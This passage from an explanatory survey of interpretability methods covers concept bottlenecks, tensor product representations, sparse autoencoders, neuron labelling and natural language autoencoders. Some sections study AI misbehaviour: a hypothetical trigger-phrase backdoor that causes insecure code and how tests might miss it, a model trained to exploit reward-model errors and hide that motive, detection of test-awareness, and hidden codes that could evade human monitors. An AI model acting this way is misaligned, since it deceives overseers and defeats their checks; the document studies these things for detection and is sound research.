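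Developers can instead give correct concepts more weight during training. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and that too much weight can stop the model from learning its task. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that limits the information flowing from the input into the concepts. The paper reports less leakage even after the researchers removed many concepts from the list, but they measured it with two older scores that Parisini and colleagues had found unreliable. Neither score falls to zero for models that can't leak by design.

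Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should keep some leakage and control where it goes. The extra information is "benign" if it supplies what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the representation that people edit. To encourage this, training also rewards the model for giving the right answer when someone sets every concept to its true value.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with a list of only 22 concepts. One model used just those concepts, while the other also had 500 unnamed numbers in its bottleneck.

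| Measure | Concepts only | Concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at identifying species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (maximum 100) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The second model also responded well when the true concepts replaced its predictions. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five numbers with the largest weights. Two copies of the concepts-only model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the concepts-only model is interpretable, the more accurate one should count as interpretable too.

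This is a good argument for building models with extra capacity, but the 22 concepts are still an incomplete explanation. Many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones, and the gap of 26 percentage points shows that the unnamed numbers matter. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, and points out that a model restricted to the same 22 concepts can't give a fuller one.

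Leakage is much less of a problem for DISCOVER because the network doesn't compute the description. A parser extracts the words and roles from the text, and each filler-role pair is either present or absent, so training can't encode extra information in a score. A role scheme can contain a lot of hidden computation, but a reader can inspect the parser. For photographs, a network usually has to detect which concepts are present.

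### Features without clear boundaries

A list consists of separate items, but some properties are continuous. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) study a more general case, in which the vectors for a concept form a curve or surface.

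A list with one vector per day could reproduce the circle perfectly, with an FVE of 1, because each of the seven vectors could match the network's vector for that day. But the list wouldn't record that Sunday is next to Monday, or that moving forward two days always means the same rotation, which are the relations that make the circle useful.

Separate labels also lose accuracy when a property varies continuously. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common. Each label covers an equal part of the day, and its vector is the average of the points in that part.

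| Description | Number of vectors | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 0.50 |
| Four parts of the day | 4 | 0.81 |
| Twelve two-hour periods | 12 | 0.977 |
| Twenty-four hours | 24 | 0.994 |
| Two directions | 2 | 1.00 |

The last description is exact and needs only two vectors, one running from midnight to noon and the other from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a value for each. However, someone has to know that the network represents the time of day as a circle before they can write this description.

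Another option is to blend labels. With a vector for every second hour, 1 p.m. can be half "noon" and half "2 p.m.", which raises the FVE for twelve labels above 0.998. McCoy and colleagues note that TPRs can include such blends of fillers or roles, but they haven't yet used blends with DISCOVER.

The table also shows that shorter periods improve the fit, so researchers can't use FVE alone to decide when to stop dividing. The same problem arises with SAEs, where training a larger dictionary often divides a general feature into several specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. A "dog" feature, for example, might become "greyhound", "terrier" and other breeds. Enough splitting would turn the dictionary into a lookup table.

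Written lists avoid this problem only because someone decides how fine the distinctions should be. Guide Labs reduced 14 million tags to 33,732 concepts, and a different grouping rule would have produced a longer or shorter list.

Binding helps when the finer features are combinations, such as "red cube", but it helps less with dog breeds, which don't divide as neatly into parts that other animals share.

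Researchers could instead decide based on the network's behaviour. They could give "greyhound" and "whippet" the same vector, run the substitution test, and keep the two apart only if the output changes. The answer would depend on the task, though. A network needs the distinction to name breeds but not to count animals, and a general language model has to do both.

### What the description leaves out

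However long the list is, it usually leaves some of the activation unexplained. Even a small residual may contain more than noise, because FVE is an average over many inputs and is hardly affected by something that matters a great deal on only a few of them.

Suppose a language model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the phrase appears in one prompt out of 10,000. The model represents the phrase with a vector whose squared length equals the total variance of its activations, so the vector is a large part of the activation when the phrase appears. Yet omitting the phrase from a description lowers the description's fraction of variance explained (FVE) by only about 0.0001.

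Substitution tests would probably miss it too. A random test set of 5,000 prompts, the number McCoy and colleagues used for letter lists, would have a 61% chance of not containing the phrase. A test set would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, and even then, one wrong answer in 30,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

The residual can also help researchers find such cases, because they can measure it for each input. Suppose the description normally leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. On a prompt with the phrase, the squared error would be roughly 110% of the variance, or 11 times its usual size. A program could flag that prompt even if nobody knew what to look for.

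This works only if the phrase occurs in the data and its vector makes up much of the activation. If the vector had a hundredth of that squared length, the error would rise only from 10% to 11% and wouldn't stand out. The vector could still control the output, since later layers can amplify a small signal. Researchers would be more likely to find it by deliberately choosing unusual prompts than by testing more random ones.

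### What more work could solve

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability in a way that helps separate practical problems from problems of principle. A function is interpretable to a person if, given the input translated into human terms, the person always works out the same answer that someone would get by translating the function's output into human terms.

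By this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, because a suitable translation and line of reasoning could exist. But it is hard to check that someone has found them. They may work on a sample of inputs and fail on the rest, and there are usually too many inputs to check individually. Even with only 100 black or white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. If 20 yes/no concepts captured everything relevant to the output, there would be only about a million combinations to check, because all images with the same description would give the same output. But if the list omits even one relevant concept, two images with the same description can give different outputs, so checking one no longer covers the other.

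The number of word-role pairs, the cost of computing and continuous features are therefore mostly problems of limited resources. Binding, blending and cheaper computing all reduce these problems. Knowledge of the task is partly a resource problem too, because experts can write more parsers and label more concepts. But more resources won't produce a written feature for a concept that nobody can put into words, such as the one that a grandmaster partly learned from AlphaZero's puzzles.

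No training method can remove the trade-off behind leakage. If the correct answer depends on something missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts must lose accuracy, and a more accurate model must get the missing information from somewhere else. A complete list would resolve this, but researchers can establish completeness only when they know every possible input, as with board games or computer-generated scenes. For open-ended text, no test can prove that a list is complete, though tests can reveal gaps. No training method can solve feature splitting either, because the right level of detail depends on the task, so there's no single correct list.

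## Can the features be found automatically?

An algorithm can search a network's activations for features, so nobody has to list them in advance. But the features it finds have labels like "role 17" or "entry 40,312", and a person or a language model then has to work out what they mean. McCoy and colleagues think DISCOVER will probably have to use features found this way before it can handle text as varied as what LLMs process.

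### Letting a network assign the roles

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, kept DISCOVER's equation but replaced the hand-written role scheme with a small recurrent network called ROLE. It works as follows:

1. ROLE starts with 50 role vectors that have no meanings.
2. It reads the input one word at a time and gives each word 50 weights that add up to 1. The word's role is the mixture of the 50 vectors with those weights.
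3. The fillers and roles go into the TPR equation, and training brings the result as close as possible to the activations of the network under study.
4. A penalty pushes the weights towards choosing a single role for each word.

The test used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes turn left, turn left, jump. A recurrent network trained on this task got 98.47% of new commands right. Soulos and colleagues then replaced its encoding of each command with a TPR:

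| Role scheme | Correct after substitution |
|---|---|
| Learned, mixtures of roles | 94.83% |
| Learned, one role per word | 92.44% |
| Neighbours | 44.00% |
| Two-way | 10.72% |
| Right to left | 6.96% |
| Left to right | 6.68% |
| Bag of words | 4.52% |
| Parse tree | 4.31% |

Someone who tried only the hand-written schemes would have concluded that this network doesn't use a TPR. The second row is the more convincing of the two learned results, because a mixture of roles could carry extra information in its exact weights, as a leaky concept score does. To rule this out, Soulos and colleagues gave each word only the role with the largest weight and fitted an ordinary TPR to those roles. This lowered the score by little more than two percentage points.

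They also worked out what most of the roles do. They studied the training commands and wrote rules that predict every role correctly in 98.7% of the test commands. Role 30 belongs only to the word "and". Role 46 goes to the last word of the part that follows "after", which is "twice" or "thrice" if that part has one. Role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after" and usually belongs to that word, but in "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" it belongs to "opposite". It seems to mark the type of command rather than a position within it, which a person writing a role scheme would be unlikely to think of.

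Soulos and colleagues confirmed that the roles matter by editing the encoding. When they swapped words in it for others of the same type, the network usually output the actions for the edited command, even after several swaps in a row.

ROLE was less informative about real sentences. It matched the activations of three of four sentence encoders more closely than any hand-written scheme did, but for InferSent, one of those three, its error was only 7% below that of the bag of words. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence there of structure built from parts. ROLE needs a single vector for the whole input, so they didn't try it on Transformers.

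### Looking for fillers and roles in newer models

Between writing a role scheme and learning one from nothing, there is a middle course: the researcher names the fillers and roles, and training finds out how the network combines them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, did this for the Othello model. Ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions to read its board, one for each pairing of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty". The new probe has one vector r for each of the 64 squares, one vector f for each of the three contents, and a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for content c on square s is

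score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀.

This is the same unbinding operation that recovers "cats" from the code for "cats chase dogs". The probe read the board with 99% accuracy, the same as the separate directions, but used 58% as many adjustable numbers. Swapping the contents of a square inside the model changed its predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules require.

But high accuracy doesn't show that the model builds its code from squares and contents. Lee and colleagues made artificial activations in which each of the 192 pairings of square and content had its own random vector, and the probe reached 99% on those too. Their better evidence is how the square vectors are arranged. In the real model, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar two square vectors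 were, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores the board as a TPR.

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) gave six ordinary language models analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and tried to read the pairing of Mexico and peso from the activations. They assigned each of 2,996 concepts a random code of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and bound two codes together by multiplying them entry by entry. With codes of four entries, if Mexico is (1, −1, 1, −1) and peso is (1, 1, −1, −1), the pair is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the pair by the code for Mexico gives back the code for peso. A separate network learned to convert a language model's activations into the code for the whole analogy.

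On average, this probe recovered the missing word 83% of the time. But in the two models that Bronzini and colleagues examined more closely, it found no concepts for about 90% of the analogies about numbers, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to".

The 83% is hard to interpret because the converting network could have learned to produce "peso" whenever it detected "Mexico", whether or not the LLM had computed that answer. The network has at least 55 million adjustable values, and the test analogies reworded pairs that had also appeared in its training. Bronzini and colleagues ran controls with scrambled activations and with unrelated concepts, but neither rules this out. Their main method also converts in only one direction, so they couldn't use it to edit the LLM's activations and see what changed.

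### Finding the roles without a list

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, went further and gave their algorithm no concepts. They start by observing that many properties exclude each other. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". A network could therefore represent all possible previous words in one region of the activation space (a subspace) and another property, such as the position in the text, in a separate subspace.

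Their method looks for a rotation of the space that reveals such subspaces. If a subspace contains only the current word, all occurrences of "cat" lie close together in it, wherever they appear in the text. They scatter in a badly chosen subspace that mixes the word with its position. The algorithm therefore adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. It begins with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share a lot of information.

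A person names a subspace by looking at inputs whose activations are similar within it. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found subspaces for the current word, the previous word, the position and the general topic. The subspaces resemble roles, and the vectors inside them resemble fillers. Naming one subspace rather than thousands of separate directions could save a lot of labelling.

GPT-2 Small is a useful test case because earlier researchers had worked out in detail how it does certain tasks. Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word, and replaced the values in one subspace at a time with those from the changed input. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71,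 compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE features and 0.21 for random ones.

They tuned their method on these same tests, which favours it somewhat. Before correction for subspace size, the SAE groups scored higher on two of the five tests.

Huang and Hahn also tested two larger models, with about 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, on texts that contradict facts the models had learned. In one example, the model reads that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later has to name the field of his prize. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace mattered only when the model answered from memory ("Physics"), and another only when it copied from the text ("Literature"). But no subspace could have fewer than 32 dimensions, so a property with few possible values, such as sentiment, would probably share a subspace with something else. Huang and Hahn also couldn't find a clear meaning for some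 of the small subspaces.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

SAEs are the largest attempt to find features automatically. An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

a = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². A typical dictionary has 64 entries for every number in the activation, so an activation of 4,096 numbers has a dictionary of 262,144 entries, of which 32 are active at a time. Other designs penalise the total size of the numbers in a instead of fixing k.

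A dictionary of this kind is a flat list, so it doesn't record that two entries share a word or a position. Zhang and McCoy trained SAEs without labels on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible people and five verbs. To check whether the dictionary had an entry for each pairing of word and position, they measured how often an entry was more active when the pairing was present than when it was absent. In three LLMs, the SAEs scored between 94% and 98%.

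An SAE can therefore find filler-role pairings by itself, at least when little else varies. But it needs 159 entries to cover them, while a TPR uses 85 vectors. Lee and colleagues suggest that, more generally, some SAE entries may be combinations like these, which would make them hard to name one by one.

### Labels and their scores

Nobody can read 262,144 entries, so researchers have a language model label each one from the texts that activate it most. This procedure comes from Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. (A neuron is one of the network's own units, not an entry in a learned dictionary.)

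There are several ways to score a label:

- **Simulation.** A language model sees only the label and a new text, and predicts how active the entry is at each token. The score is the correlation with the real activity.
- **Detection.** The model picks out the texts that activate the entry.
- **Fuzzing.** Some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the entry.

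Bills and colleagues' labels did badly on simulation, in which a model predicts a neuron's activations from its label. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. Labels also tend to be too broad, and they change with the prompt and the model that writes them. Even a high score can be misleading, because the scoring model may predict activations well from its own knowledge of text.

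All three scores concern what makes an entry active. They don't measure its effect on the network's output, so some researchers also test labels with causal interventions.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made control versions by replacing the trained values with random ones of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on both versions, had Llama-3.1-70B label a sample of 100 entries from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

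In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the two were easier to tell apart in the smallest models. The labels scored close to chance only in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

These high scores can reflect accurate labels. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "dog" that is accurately labeled "the word dog". Heap and colleagues found that the entries from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. A label score measures whether the label fits the entry, but not whether the network had to learn anything to produce that entry.

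Random networks were easier to detect in the chess and protein experiments, where researchers compared the features with facts that aren't visible in a single token. Aggregate label scores for language models don't require such a comparison, so Heap and colleagues recommend running the random-network control routinely.

### What the model loses

The substitution test puts the rebuilt activation ĥ in place of h. Researchers then measure the model's loss, which is high when it gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. To put the damage on a common scale, they compare it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

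share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L).

Here L is the loss of the unchanged model. Suppose it is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.2 with the SAE and to 12 with zeros. The share recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 0.98. This is close to 1 only because zeros raise the loss so much. A rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would be a serious drop in a language model's ability, since developers often use many times more computing power to lower the loss by that much.

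Computing power is therefore a more revealing measure. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even 16 million entries left out a good deal that GPT-4 uses.

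TPRs reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy very little, but they covered only six narrow tasks, while an SAE has to work on any text. The SAE has the advantage of starting from the real activation rather than from a written description of the prompt. The SAE test doesn't use the labels, so it would give the same result if every label were wrong.

### More than one meaning, and models that describe themselves

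Most labelling methods assume that each entry or neuron has one meaning. If a neuron responds to both legal clauses and recipes, a single label will be either vague or incomplete. Kopf and colleagues (2025) introduced PRISM, which sorts the texts that activate a feature into groups and describes each group separately. They applied it to neurons as well as SAE features, and had people judge how varied the meanings were. Several labels describe a mixed feature more accurately than one, but they make the explanation longer, and each additional label has to be checked.

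In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to describe features directly from their vectors. They used existing labels as the correct answers, and tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to describe features they hadn't seen. A model generally described its own features better than another model did, even a more capable one. This reduces the work of labelling, but a model trained on existing labels can also learn their mistakes.

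### Going back to single neurons

All these methods search for directions because single numbers in an activation are usually hard to interpret. Neurons are a partial exception. They are the thousands of intermediate values computed by a block in each Transformer layer, which adds a combination of them to the activation. The block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neurons would change what the network computes. Training is therefore more likely to give each neuron a distinct role. For years, however, many neurons seemed to have several unrelated roles.

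In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but changing the design while keeping the same size and training data raised the share to at least 99%. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative values are counted separately.

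That is much higher than the 0.3% of neurons that had high simulation scores in 2023. But the figures measure different things, since a neuron can have one main function and still be active at times that its label doesn't predict. The models and the methods of description have also changed.

Other researchers have provided some support. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, describe neurons as sparse, easy to summarise and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero. In one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer selected for a token raised the loss by just 2.9%.

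inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an explanation of one token would therefore get longer as models grow.

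*Media Monitor* (2026) relays two other objections from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

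Setting weak neurons to zero doesn't test the descriptions either, since the remaining neurons keep their real values. A researcher could instead calculate those values from the written descriptions and measure how well the model still predicts text.

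## Can free text take the place of a fixed list?

Explaining a single token neuron by neuron could take thousands of written descriptions, but one passage of prose could describe the whole activation. Prose can also combine features without anyone listing the combination beforehand, as "a Korean court chronicle that is about to name a dynasty" does with a place, a genre and an expectation. It can express relations too, since "cats chase dogs" makes clear who chases whom without a separate scheme for marking roles.

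### From an activation to prose and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, involve three copies of a language model. One is the target, the model under study, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer turns the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. For one activation, it works like this:

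1. The target reads some text. The researchers take its activation at one token, from a layer about two thirds of the way through, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation takes the place of that token's own vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads only the snippets and computes a vector from them. It has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

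Copies of the target model can't do this without further training. They have never been given an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text cut off at random points and asked it to summarize what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

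The rest of the training is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several passages for the same activation h, and each passage gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's vector. If three passages lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes passages like the third more likely and passages like the first less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same passages to reduce its error. Each doubling of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount, to a final value between 0.6 and 0.8.

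The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs write English because they started from English and were penalized for drifting away from it. Šekrst and Geld describe this penalty as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the original writing style.

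Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) retrained NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani took part in its fellows program, so this isn't an independent replication.

### What a reader can learn from the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five prediction tasks to check whether the prose becomes more informative during training. One task uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square either always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one. A grader has to work out which from the explanation alone. Other tasks involve classifying texts or inferring user traits such as occupation.

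Scores improved during training for all three target models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the classification score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA is more useful, at least across different target models. A language model that could read the original text would probably score well on all five tasks, so good scores on them don't show that an NLA is necessary.

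Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on tasks that it couldn't do well from the text alone. It had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essay writer. With nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations therefore contained information that the model didn't use well when asked directly. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the answers from the text far more accurately.

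Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate undesirable behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it, so researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

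Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the model that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this motive. An AI agent then had to discover the motive without access to the training data. Agents with an NLA succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

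The most widely discussed use is to detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. NLA explanations indicated this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. These percentages are useful only for comparison, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. A larger sample would have given higher figures.

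### Checking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that uses features such as word order or punctuation to pass on information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, shuffling the snippets and translating the text into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

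Two other kinds of rewriting hurt reconstruction much more: shortening the explanation to two or three sentences, and making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers point out that worse reconstruction is unsurprising when a rewrite removes information. But the second result also means that contradictory claims help the reconstructor, even though they can't all be true.

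These checks would miss a different kind of code. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "German" for every French text and "French" for every German one, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The FVE would not change, and a paraphrase would keep the wrong word, but the text would mislead every reader. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score changes under a consistent relabelling of this kind. A high score therefore can't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.

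The swap would be easy to catch by comparing the explanations with the texts. Claims about what the model is planning or has concluded are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Editing the explanation can test whether its words have the expected effect on the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit.

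They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, the edited activation is

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the size of the edit, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At that size and above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also chose the size of the edit themselves, since the explanation determined only its direction.

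An edit that contains the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

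TPR edits worked 90.3% of the time in GPT-OSS, but they changed every affected token at every layer, while the rabbit edit changed one token at one layer.

### False sentences in a good reconstruction

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text given to the target model. The rabbit explanation, for example, includes the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined.

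The explanations are more reliable about themes than about details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing give a similar example, a text about a Korean language program that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize. The explanation correctly places a Korean language event at an American university, but names Berkeley and Loyola Chicago instead of Cornell.

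A false claim can improve the reconstruction. Suppose one number in the activation stands for Korean court history, and its value is 4. The reconstructor turns "the text is about Korean history" into 3. If the verbalizer adds "and mentions King Sejong", the reconstructor raises the value to 4, because texts that mention Sejong are strongly about Korean court history. The error falls from 1 to 0, even though the text never mentions Sejong. The added claim works as an intensifier, but a reader would take it as a fact about the text.

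Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right theme hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than relying on single sentences.

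Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described the Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. Adding the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

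Their experiments also show that better reconstruction can make an explanation less useful. After the first 100 steps, the FVE kept rising, but explanations became less likely to mention how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book excerpt was written. Because the verbalizer has limited space, details that help the reconstructor more can replace details that matter more to people.

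An NLA can help its reconstructor by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for finished NLAs, although the target models differ. An NLA could therefore reach a respectable FVE by quoting recent words, even though the quotes would explain very little.

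However, NLAs do more than copy the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three versions of one language model, each trained to keep a different secret word. A verbalizer trained on the original model gave a different answer for each version. All three received the same prompt, so the differences must have come from the activations.

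### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of almost 100 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent false versions with one or two claims changed. For example, a story about shifting between realities might become one about time travel. A second language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation.

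The score is the share of rivals that end up ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Some rivals are recognisable without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversation and used the result as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

When the judge read Qwen's explanations, the score was 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which closes only 12% of the gap to a perfect score. Gemma's explanations closed 26% of the gap, and reading the conversation itself closed nearly 100%. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

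The gap comes partly from the study's design, because Denamganaï kept only rival accounts that another model had rejected when given the conversation. A single activation may also lack the detail needed to distinguish such similar accounts. Simple probes trained on the activations didn't do much better than the explanations.

A further test shows more clearly that the free-text explanations omit information. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing saw little improvement on a similar task and suggested that the activations might not contain the information. Denamganaï's probe result makes that less likely for these two models.

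### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example about instructions that the target model had received. They can then ask it directly about things that an NLA's output may never mention.

The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence. In the language-switching case, there was also little obvious reason to ask about Russian.

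Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles with extra training. Slightly rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10%, and they gave confident but false answers. When asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one oracle produced a false explanation about memorable brand names. Verbalizers made better oracles than untrained copies of the target, but so did models trained only to reproduce the words before the activation, which takes less computing. In Denamganaï's test of true and false accounts, an oracle's answer gave the judge a gain of 19%, so oracles don't solve the problem either.

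### Prose compared with fillers and roles

| | TPRs | NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Short sentences and six narrow tasks | Any text the target can read |
| Precision | Each filler-role pair has its own vector | No sentence has a vector of its own, and the wording changes from one run to the next |
| Source of the vocabulary | A researcher | English, with the verbalizer choosing the words |
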